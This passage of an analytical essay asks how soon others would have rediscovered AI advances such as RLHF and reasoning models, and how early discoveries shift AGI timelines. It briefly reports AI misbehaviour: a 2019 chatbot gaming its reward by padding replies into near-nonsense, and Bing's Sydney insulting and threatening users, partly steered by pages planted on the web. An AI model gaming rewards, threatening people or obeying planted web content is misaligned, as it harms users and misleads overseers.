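The measured rates also depend on how closely two discoveries must match to count as the same. Two papers that borrow the same word from another field may use it for different purposes, and two teams studying closely related proteins may learn different things. The patent office applied a much stricter test, which is probably one reason its rate is more than a hundred times lower. The classic lists are looser and count Edison's and Swan's light bulbs as one invention, whatever their differences.

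How replaceable an AI idea is depends on when somebody would have found an adequate substitute, which could be much sooner than somebody would have found the exact idea. If another company would have found a different method that did the same job, the first method's absence would have delayed progress only until then. A cruder method that needed ten times as much computing power might not have been adequate, even if a history book would treat it as the same discovery, because having only that method might have delayed the field for years.

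### Copying after an announcement

AI companies copy one another quickly, but that doesn't show that they would soon have had the same ideas on their own. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model about ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released the full version, R1, with a paper explaining the training method, and small university teams soon reproduced parts of it.

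DeepSeek had an advantage that an independent discoverer would not have had. OpenAI kept its training recipe and its model's raw reasoning secret, but it had announced that the approach worked and published graphs in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. Competitors now knew which approach to try and could be confident that it would work, so the announcement raised both n and p. Some imitators don't even need to search for a method, because they can train their own model on answers from someone else's.

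An announcement like this is unlikely to slow competitors down, so the ten weeks are closer to a lower limit on the rediscovery delay than to an estimate of it.

Work that others had done before the announcement is better evidence. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published a paper in which it used reinforcement learning to make a language model better at mathematics. In August, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study of how much a model improves when it can use more computing power while answering. Several groups were evidently close, so a delay of ten years is hard to believe, although a year or more is quite possible. Judging how replaceable RLHF was also requires looking at what others were doing before they could have learned of it.

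### The claim that the path is fixed

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay by the company Mechanize, takes the case for replaceability much further. It compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" along the easiest path, and argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation. The essay relies partly on multiple discovery and partly on the similar technologies that civilisations developed in isolation from one another.

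Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells AI companies simulated workplaces for training agents, and its stated aim is to automate all work. If automation will come regardless, a company that helps bring it about bears much less responsibility for it. This interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The writer Kevin Kelly had made a similar case in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He argued that measurable trends in technology hold steady despite attempts to shift them, that early societies on different continents developed technologies in a similar order, and that most inventions have been made independently by more than one person. This suggests that the order of discoveries is fairly robust. But the dispute about safety researchers is about dates, and the same evidence is much less reassuring there. Writing arose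 independently in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica, but more than two thousand years apart. Mechanize also leaves the timing open, since it presents the remaining choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to automate.

Keller, who is more sympathetic to technological determinism than most people, replied to Mechanize in *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller agrees that how a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is, but objects that Mechanize offers no evidence for its second claim, that a highly automated world will be very good by default. *Human agency at stake*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that its outcomes diverge, because power is so unequal that a few people's actions matter far more than everyone else's. If so, it can matter who makes a discovery first even when someone was bound to make it.

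### The Navier–Stokes results of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. Quanta Magazine reported that two groups announced major results on this question within 12 hours of each other in September 2026, apparently a case of multiple discovery.

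The approach that succeeded on this famous problem was little known. The official statement of the problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Most experts left the force out because they assumed it made no difference, according to Scientific American. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, realised that it might offer a way to solve the problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up their approach about a year before the announcements. Buckmaster wrote that he knew of almost nobody else working on it, so the model's n was tiny for this approach even though it was large for the problem.

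Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress until 15 August, when, with much help from language models, they proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, under a smooth force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, where a group of about 10,000 proved blowup with a smooth force 88 hours after the first agents had started.

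The two groups' results were not quite the same. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a result for the forced Euler equations, while OpenAI had results for the unforced Euler equations and the forced Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster and Alpöge also believed they had a result for a modified version of Navier–Stokes, but they had not finished checking it.

It is disputed whether the two efforts were independent. Buckmaster said Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He says he asked whether the company had trained on them and got no answer, but he did not claim to know that it had. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its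 models. It later told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have had any influence. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this statement on Mastodon and asked about all the earlier prompts.

Both groups could draw on the same published research. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's paper refers to work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

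Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the rumour affected when it tried its new model on famous problems. The rumour suggested that these problems had become solvable, much as the o1 announcement had shown competitors that reasoning models worked. Without it, OpenAI would probably still have tried them, perhaps a few weeks or months later.

The delay would probably have been short without OpenAI, too. Before the company's release, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that extending the pair's work to Navier–Stokes looked very feasible in the near future. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, as Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They knew by then that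 OpenAI had solved the forced version, so the ten weeks between the two results are not a clean measurement of the delay either.

A third group provides the clearest sign that the field was ready. On the day of the September announcements, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar released evidence that the unforced Euler equations blow up. Anima on AI (2026) explains in *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* that they had used a neural network to find an approximate solution but had not yet turned it into a full proof. Tao (2026) called the result completely independent and the timing a coincidence.

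### AI researchers and the delay

Ten thousand agents running on the same model are equivalent to far fewer than ten thousand independent researchers, because they are likely to try similar things and miss the same ones. OpenAI tried to compensate by steering groups of agents towards different approaches and passing the most useful findings between them. Even so, it could assemble this workforce in days, faster than any university could have moved thousands of mathematicians to a new problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported the cost as "millions of dollars".

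The cost soon fell. In October OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open mathematical problems, most of them full solutions and the rest largely special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per success. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The years people have already spent on a problem like this are no longer much guide to how long it will remain open.

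If AI raised np tenfold everywhere, a delay of ten years would shrink to one year and a delay of six months to 18 days. Delays would fall by the most time for neglected ideas, which would weaken the case that safety researchers' unusual ideas bring AGI much closer. But somebody has to direct the agents to those ideas. The 4,000 problems were already on a list, and software can check a mathematical proof, whereas a new way to train AI systems is not on any such list and takes experiments and chips to test. Tao (2026) argues that identifying promising problems is now the scarce resource in mathematics. If the same is true in AI research, a safety researcher who asks an unusual question may be harder to replace than one who answers a familiar question.

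Tao also warned that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort, so researchers have reason to stop sharing promising directions. Such secrecy lengthens the delay. Researchers who cannot read one another's work have fewer results to build on, which lowers p, and they may drift towards different topics, as scientists did after 1914. They also keep looking for things that somebody has already found. Lück and colleagues found that when the US patent office began to publish applications earlier, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15%.

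Whether an idea leaves the company therefore matters for a safety researcher at an AI company. A method that stays inside one company speeds up only that company, at least until staff leave or word spreads. Keeping the details secret may not stop other companies from pursuing the idea. OpenAI's effort on Navier–Stokes, for example, began with a rumour that contained no mathematics.

Secrecy also makes past delays harder to measure. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method and nobody else publishes anything like it for two years. Another company may have been using the same method privately all along. The two-year gap would then make the safety team look far less replaceable than it was.

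## Learning from human feedback: whether others would have developed it

RLHF is a good test of the claim that someone else would soon have had the idea, because several groups outside the safety community published similar work in the same years.

### How RLHF works

In image recognition, a developer can label a set of pictures once and reuse it for many models. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains why this doesn't work for a system that people train by judging what it does. When there are many possible outputs, the judgements apply only to the system that produced them, so a new system needs new ones. Human judgements are also slow to collect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues found that contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips, whereas a system that learns by trial and error can need thousands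 of hours of practice.

RLHF avoids this because the reward model, once trained on people's choices, can be used in their place. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and training the language model against it.

Suppose a person has compared two answers to a prompt x. Call the chosen answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₂. The reward model gives each answer a score r(x, y), and developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning pairwise choices into a ranking:

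P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 1 means that a person should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in much the same way. The developers adjust the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

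loss = −log P(y₁ beats y₂)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning, and 1.31 if it gave that answer only a 27% chance.

When the developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, they add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the reward

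R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training, and β sets the penalty's strength. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23.

The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen. Without the penalty, a language model can drift towards nonsense that happens to score well. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) saw a similar failure in a chatbot rewarded for things like asking questions. With no penalty for drifting, it learned to ask a question at every turn and pad each reply to the maximum length, in sentences that barely made sense.

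### How OpenAI developed it

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He says he wanted to make more ambitious alignment methods possible, such as having AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Those methods also depend on learning from expensive human evaluations. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to and many alignment researchers thought this kind of training was impractical.

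When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using a program to simulate human feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. In the resulting paper, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks, including about an hour to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They presented the work partly as a response to concerns that an AI system's objectives might not match human values.

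Applying RLHF to language took longer. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype using LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time, wanting to start with RLHF and move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of that year, but the team didn't publish its first results until September 2019.

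Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 using people's choices of the best of four texts. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. When trained to summarize articles, the models mostly copied whole sentences even after 60,000 choices, and people did not prefer the summaries to the article's first three sentences.

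Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. A follow-up paper on summaries brought the method close to commercial use. Ryan Lowe then led the work that became InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI announced it in January 2022. Christiano had left a year earlier, and Jan Leike, one of his 2017 co-authors, had succeeded him. The people who started and led these projects were mostly trying to make AI safer.

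### Similar work elsewhere

The basic idea was older than OpenAI. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a system and signals approval or disapproval. The system learns to predict these signals and acts on its predictions. Other researchers worked on preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare or rank behaviours. Christiano and colleagues list ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on learning from human ratings or rankings, and they credit Akrour's group with using the same basic approach in 2012. That group tested it on small problems and relied on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues say their main contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep neural networks.

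Others were already moving in that direction. In September 2017, three months after the OpenAI paper, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to deep networks. Stone was a coauthor. With 15 minutes of human feedback and an ordinary laptop, the system learned to play Atari bowling better than its human trainers. *Deep TAMER* discusses the OpenAI paper, but its method came from eight years of work on TAMER, and the researchers had probably started before the OpenAI paper appeared. The method was simpler than RLHF, because the system just took whichever action it predicted the trainer would like best at that moment.

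Translation researchers came closer to what companies do today. In July 2017, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* described a translation system that learned from simulated ratings. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (May 2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected real people's ratings of 800 translations, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. The system improved by more than one point on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality. They also tried a Bradley–Terry model on pairwise choices, but it predicted quality less well than a model of five-point ratings.

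This was RLHF on text, 16 months before OpenAI published its own version. Kreutzer and colleagues cited the 2017 paper but built mainly on earlier translation research that had used simulated feedback. Researchers had already tried using online shoppers' ratings, but 148,000 star ratings for about 70,000 translated product titles gave disappointing results, probably because the ratings were unreliable.

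A laboratory in Darmstadt pursued the same idea for summaries. In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) used Bradley–Terry to rank possible summaries from a user's preferences, then reinforcement learning to find a highly ranked one. Most of the users were simulated, and the system ran on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The paper mentioned the 2017 paper only as one example of a recent trend. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) added neural networks and more real users in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*.

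In September 2019, the same month as the OpenAI language paper, the Darmstadt group published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019). They trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries, using essentially the Bradley–Terry loss, and then used it to train two summarisation systems. Readers rated one of these systems 2.52 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two rival systems. Böhm and colleagues suggested trying the idea on translation and dialogue next. They did not cite the 2017 paper, though some of them knew it from their earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues called the Darmstadt study concurrent with theirs.

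Dialogue researchers contributed an important part of OpenAI's method. In 2017, Jaques had trained a music-composing system using a penalty for drifting from its starting model. She and her colleagues applied the penalty to chatbots in July 2019, and Ziegler and colleagues credited both papers for their own penalty. Jaques and colleagues drew rewards from signs such as the user's mood and the length of the conversation, rather than from a reward model trained on comparisons. They thought that asking people for explicit feedback, as OpenAI had, would not scale. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (2019), another group improved a dialogue system with models trained to evaluate conversations.

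| Work | Date | Human feedback | Learned a reward? | What it trained | Cited the 2017 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnell and colleagues | September 2017 | Live approval or disapproval | Yes | Atari player | Yes |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | May 2018 | Ratings of 800 translations | Yes | Translation system | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | August 2018 | Preferences, mostly simulated | Yes | Sentence selector | Yes, in passing |
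| Jaques and colleagues | July 2019 | Users' reactions in chats | No | Chatbot | Yes, as an approach that doesn't scale |
| Böhm and colleagues | September 2019 | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | Yes | Summarisation systems | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues (OpenAI) | September 2019 | Up to 60,000 choices | Yes | GPT-2 | Yes |

By the end of 2019, researchers outside OpenAI had used every part of the method, but they hadn't applied the whole of it to a large, general-purpose language model. Each group was focused on a particular task, and few had the computing power to do much more.

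It is harder to judge how independent the translation and summarisation groups were. Casper and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with a key role in drawing deep reinforcement learning researchers' attention to human feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, treats the paper as an extension of earlier preference-based methods, which can also be true. The translation and summarisation groups had their own reasons to want human feedback, because the automatic scores they relied on often didn't match human readers' judgments. Without OpenAI, they would probably have reached similar results, perhaps a little later.

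### Would another company have built it?

Christiano argues that RLHF was certain to be developed eventually. His team worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he argues that someone else would have done the work once it did. He believes John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and he thinks Schulman would have built RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3. He was also lead author on the paper that introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used.

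Oliver Habryka was unconvinced. He said that in the more than two years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also remembered safety researchers defending their work on RLHF by saying that it probably wouldn't happen without them. If so, they could not later excuse its side effects by saying that it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF wouldn't happen without them, and that his work was valuable because it got RLHF done earlier.

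DeepMind's work on RLHF also fits Habryka's argument, because some of the same people were involved. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. One of the Sparrow paper's senior authors was Irving, who had started OpenAI's language project, and DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper. So neither DeepMind nor Anthropic shows what a company would have done without this group of researchers.

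Google's LaMDA is a better test of whether others would have developed the method. In January 2022, Google researchers described how they had collected human ratings of this chatbot's replies and trained it to predict them. The chatbot used these predictions to discard replies that were likely to be unsafe and choose the best of the rest. Google had not used the predictions for reinforcement learning, but adding that step would not have required a new idea, since researchers had been training text systems by reinforcement learning on automatic scores since 2015.

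The long wait is still surprising, because outsiders didn't have to rediscover the method. OpenAI had published it, and Ziegler and colleagues had released code for a small model. Christiano says there was little to gain at first, because most of the follow-up work to RLHF did not work very well with GPT-3 and only started working with later models. If he is right, the years before 2022 are better evidence of how little companies wanted RLHF at the time than of how long they would have taken to develop it once they wanted it.

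After ChatGPT, other companies adopted RLHF quickly. By the middle of 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, it was a key part of training Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But Google and Meta had already seen that RLHF worked, so the eight months between ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat show how long it took to copy the method, not how long it would have taken to develop it independently.

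That leaves Schulman, but Habryka objected that Schulman had safety motives too, and might have dropped the project if someone had argued forcefully that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Later events partly support both views. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment, so he evidently did care about safety. But by then he had spent years helping to make OpenAI's chatbots useful to millions of people, and their commercial success had not deterred him.

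If only Christiano's and Irving's projects had never happened, Schulman could still have developed learning from human feedback, since he would have been at OpenAI with the right skills. But he has to be left out too if the question is what the field would have done without anyone motivated by safety.

### Would something simpler have been enough?

Christiano also argued that RLHF was less important than people think. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. Habryka thought that good conversations would be much harder to produce in the necessary quantity, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, including over controversial statements, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that the underlying models were too weak.

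For most of 2022, OpenAI sold models that it had trained with a simpler method than RLHF, even though it already knew how to do RLHF. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002 learned by imitating demonstrations written by people and model outputs that people had scored highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released a few days before ChatGPT, used full RLHF with PPO. Christiano had seen direct comparisons between the two models that suggested the newer one was a real but modest improvement.

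The comparison is imperfect for two reasons. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as a different method. The older model also used human feedback. OpenAI had people rate its models' outputs and kept only those that scored 7 out of 7, which is a crude way of doing what a reward model does.

Even if RLHF improves answers only modestly on average, it could make a larger difference in the worst cases. One participant in the discussion suggested that imitation might produce good answers nearly as often as RLHF but do worse at avoiding bad ones. Avoiding bad answers may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

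Habryka thought he saw an example in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. Users soon published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka argued that if that was right, the next-best method had produced something that wasn't economically viable, and RLHF had mattered a great deal.

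Gwern himself warned that there were other differences. Bing's chatbot could search the web, and some users planted pages there to influence it. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Habryka was sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training without RLHF would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, and this crude fix was enough to keep the chatbot on the market. The argument is weak evidence either way, because it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained one system.

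In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities published LIMA, a more direct test of imitation. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning or a reward model. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. Here too, the two systems had different underlying models. LIMA also did worse where Habryka would have expected it to, giving safe answers to only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

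*Direct Preference Optimization*, released the same month (2023), introduced a simpler way to use human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For the model that maximises the penalised reward R, the score of an answer equals β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put the β log expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores and train the language model directly on people's choices. In the published experiments, the method matched or outperformed RLHF with PPO.

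This shows that developers could have done without most of RLHF's machinery, but not that they would have found the shortcut if RLHF had never existed, because the derivation starts from RLHF's objective. Still, researchers outside OpenAI had most of the ingredients. The Bradley–Terry model was already 71 years old, and Jaques and colleagues had worked out what the best model looks like under this kind of penalty.

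Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 learn largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program can confirm that a sum is right or that code passes its tests, so no person has to judge the result. This approach draws less on RLHF, since it continues the older practice of training on automatic scores. It substitutes well for human feedback in mathematics and programming, but no program can check whether a reply is tactful or an essay is clear. DeepSeek used checkable rewards to train R1's reasoning and then, for more general requests, added reward models based on human preferences.

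Companies rarely disclose how they train their current models, but RLHF does not seem to have disappeared. Published training recipes, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 from 2024, combine imitation, training on preferences and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team was still improving the original method. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model continually as people made their choices, which greatly reduced the feedback they needed. This suggests that Google DeepMind did not consider RLHF obsolete, though it doesn't prove that the company's products use it.

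### The rediscovery delay

How much later others would have developed the method depends on what counts as the discovery. Akrour's group had the idea of learning a reward from human preferences by 2012, so that idea would not have been delayed. Kreutzer and colleagues used such a reward to train a text system before OpenAI published its version, so there would have been little delay there either. The one step others might have been slow to take was using the method to turn a large language model into a general assistant. OpenAI released its first products of this kind in late 2022, so any delay is measured from then.

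If imitation and other simple methods would have been good enough, the delay would have been perhaps four months, while a company wrote demonstrations and dealt with bad answers. Otherwise, somebody would have had to build RLHF. Schulman's team had the expertise and the models, and might have needed about a year. Without that team, suppose that ten other groups had good enough models and that each had a 5% chance per year of putting the whole method together. The expected delay would then be 1/(10 × 0.05), or two years.

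These figures are guesses, and so are the chances of each outcome. LIMA and text-davinci-002 make it more likely than not that simpler methods would have sufficed, say 60%. If Schulman's team would have gone ahead in half of the remaining cases, the expected delay is

0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 9.6 months

A reasonable range is therefore four months to two years, with an average of a little under one year. Half of that average comes from the one case in five where simple methods fail and Schulman's team doesn't step in.

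The estimated delay depends most on whether the substitutes were good enough. If they certainly were, the delay would be four months, and if they certainly were not, it would average 18 months. The estimate depends less on whether Schulman's team would have built RLHF when it was needed. The average falls to about seven months if the team certainly would have, and rises to 12 if it certainly would not have.

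The two-year figure for other groups could be too high or too low. If chatbots had kept embarrassing the companies that sold them, many more people would have looked for a remedy, and a year might have been enough. But most of those people would have read the 2017 paper or work that drew on it. If safety researchers had never taken up human feedback, other groups would have had less to build on and might have taken longer.

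## How an early advance changes the arrival date of powerful AI

If safety researchers gave the field RLHF nine months early, they brought AGI at most nine months closer. How much of the head start lasts depends on whether early progress makes later progress faster.

### The compounding argument

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, argued that a slight gain early in a line of research could bring catastrophe much closer. It was partly a reply to Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF. Conjecture accepted that somebody might have developed RLHF or something like it eventually. But progress in a line of research often looks exponential until people have exhausted it, so a small head start can grow into a large one. A graph shows two exponential curves, one of which starts a little above the other and reaches the level of the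 first "lethal" AGI much sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected in the comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the graph presented a huge gain as a small one. The "small increase" cut the time left until catastrophe by a third to a half, so it equaled all the progress the field would otherwise have made in the time that was cut. Shah thought a gain that large would take something like a training method that gave GPT-3's performance for GPT-2's computing power. Another reader pointed out that a jump that brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15 must be equal to five years of progress. If capability doubles every six months, that is a thousandfold gain.

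Conjecture answered that the graph was only a reminder that effects compound, and gave an example in money. If a discovery attracts an extra 2 billion dollars of investment, and this grows by 20% a year, it will be far more than 2 billion after ten years (12.4 billion). Shah asked why anyone would measure the effect in dollars, and the question was a fair one, because everyone else's investment grows too. Suppose the field was already investing 100 billion dollars a year, also growing by 20% a year. The extra money is 2% of that at the start and still 2% after ten years, so investment stays about 40 days ahead of where it would have been.

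### Exponential growth

Shah's wider claim was that compounding makes no difference if capability grows exponentially. Let C be the level of capability, measured by something like the amount of useful work that a fixed budget buys, and let it grow at a constant rate k:

dC/dt = kC

Capability then doubles every T = ln 2 / k years. If a discovery suddenly raises C by a fraction ε, the field reaches every later milestone sooner by

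time saved = ln(1 + ε) / k = T × log₂(1 + ε)

With a doubling time of six months, a 1% gain saves about 2.6 days, the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. The saving is the same whether AGI is two or twenty years away. On a graph of progress with and without the gain, the vertical gap between the curves widens over time, but the horizontal gap, which shows the change in arrival date, stays the same.

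This rule also holds in any other model where the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, including an S-curve. In such models, a discovery just moves the field ahead along the curve it was already on.

The 2.6-day estimate holds only if nobody else would have made the discovery before AGI. If somebody else would have made it a year later, the early discovery puts the field 1% ahead for that year. After that, the field would have had the same 1% anyway, so the early discovery doesn't bring AGI sooner unless AGI arrives during that year. In this model, a nine-month head start on RLHF has no lasting effect.

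Conjecture also warned that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own. They do in this model, where a hundred gains of 1% would multiply capability by 2.7 and save 8.6 months, provided nobody else would have made any of them before AGI.

### Faster-than-exponential growth

A commenter who had joined OpenAI agreed with Shah about exponential growth but thought that compounding might matter under a hyperbolic model, where the growth rate itself rises as capability improves. That could happen because better AI systems can do more of the research on their successors. A simple version adds an exponent a:

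dC/dt = kC^(1+a)

The growth rate is now kC^a. If a is 0, growth is exponential. If a is 0.5, making AI four times as capable doubles the growth rate.

The equation is easier to solve in terms of u = C^(−a), which falls at a constant rate of ak per year as capability rises. The time left until any milestone is therefore proportional to how far u still has to fall. A small fractional gain ε in capability lowers u by a fraction of about aε.

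Let u₀ be today's value, and let D be the rediscovery delay. If somebody makes the discovery today, the value after D years is

u₀(1 − aε) − akD

If the field has to wait D years for the discovery, the value at that point is

(u₀ − akD)(1 − aε)

With the wait, u ends up higher by a²kεD. Since u falls by ak each year, the field that waited needs an extra aεD years to catch up:

time saved ≈ aεD

With a = 0.5, ε = 1% and a delay of one year, the early discovery brings powerful AI about 1.8 days closer. Roughly, the field is 1% more capable for a year, which makes it grow 0.5% faster, and 0.5% of a year is 1.8 days. If RLHF made AI systems 10% more capable (an invented figure) and others would have needed 9.6 months to develop it, it brought AGI about two weeks closer.

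Jones's equation from the discussion of crowding gives some idea of a. If AI systems did all the research, research effort would rise in proportion to the technology itself, and a would equal λ − β. Researchers have estimated only the ratio of λ to β, so the value of a again depends on how strong crowding is.

| Ratio of λ to β | λ | a | Time saved by a 1% gain one year early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.7 hours |
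| 1.07 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 6 hours |
| 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill, language models) | 0.3 | 0.14 | 12 hours |
| 1.89 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 1.7 days |

So 0.5 is a high value unless crowding is weak. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown. The ratio of these two growth rates is therefore probably above 1, which would make *a* positive once AI does the research.

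The feedback is weaker than the table assumes while people still do much of the work. Soon after Anthropic released its Mythos model in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. Researchers have since handed much more work to AI agents, so *a* has probably risen.

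### What the two models leave out

The exponential model doesn't include AI speeding up AI research. It also keeps the growth rate constant, although companies can't raise spending at the same pace forever.

The faster-than-exponential model has the opposite problem, because its capability becomes infinite on a definite date. If capability doubles every six months at today's rate and a is 0.5, that date is only 17 months away. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Much depends on how long the feedback loop takes, because someone has to build a better model and use it for research before it can speed anything up. If that takes six months, a one-year head start allows only two rounds.

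Both models also assume that progress depends only on current capability, but the number of people companies hire matters too. In Jones's equation, with research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, a head start shrinks because the easy ideas run out, even if nobody else makes the same discovery. With λ at 0.3, a gain worth 2.6 days today is worth less than one day after five years.

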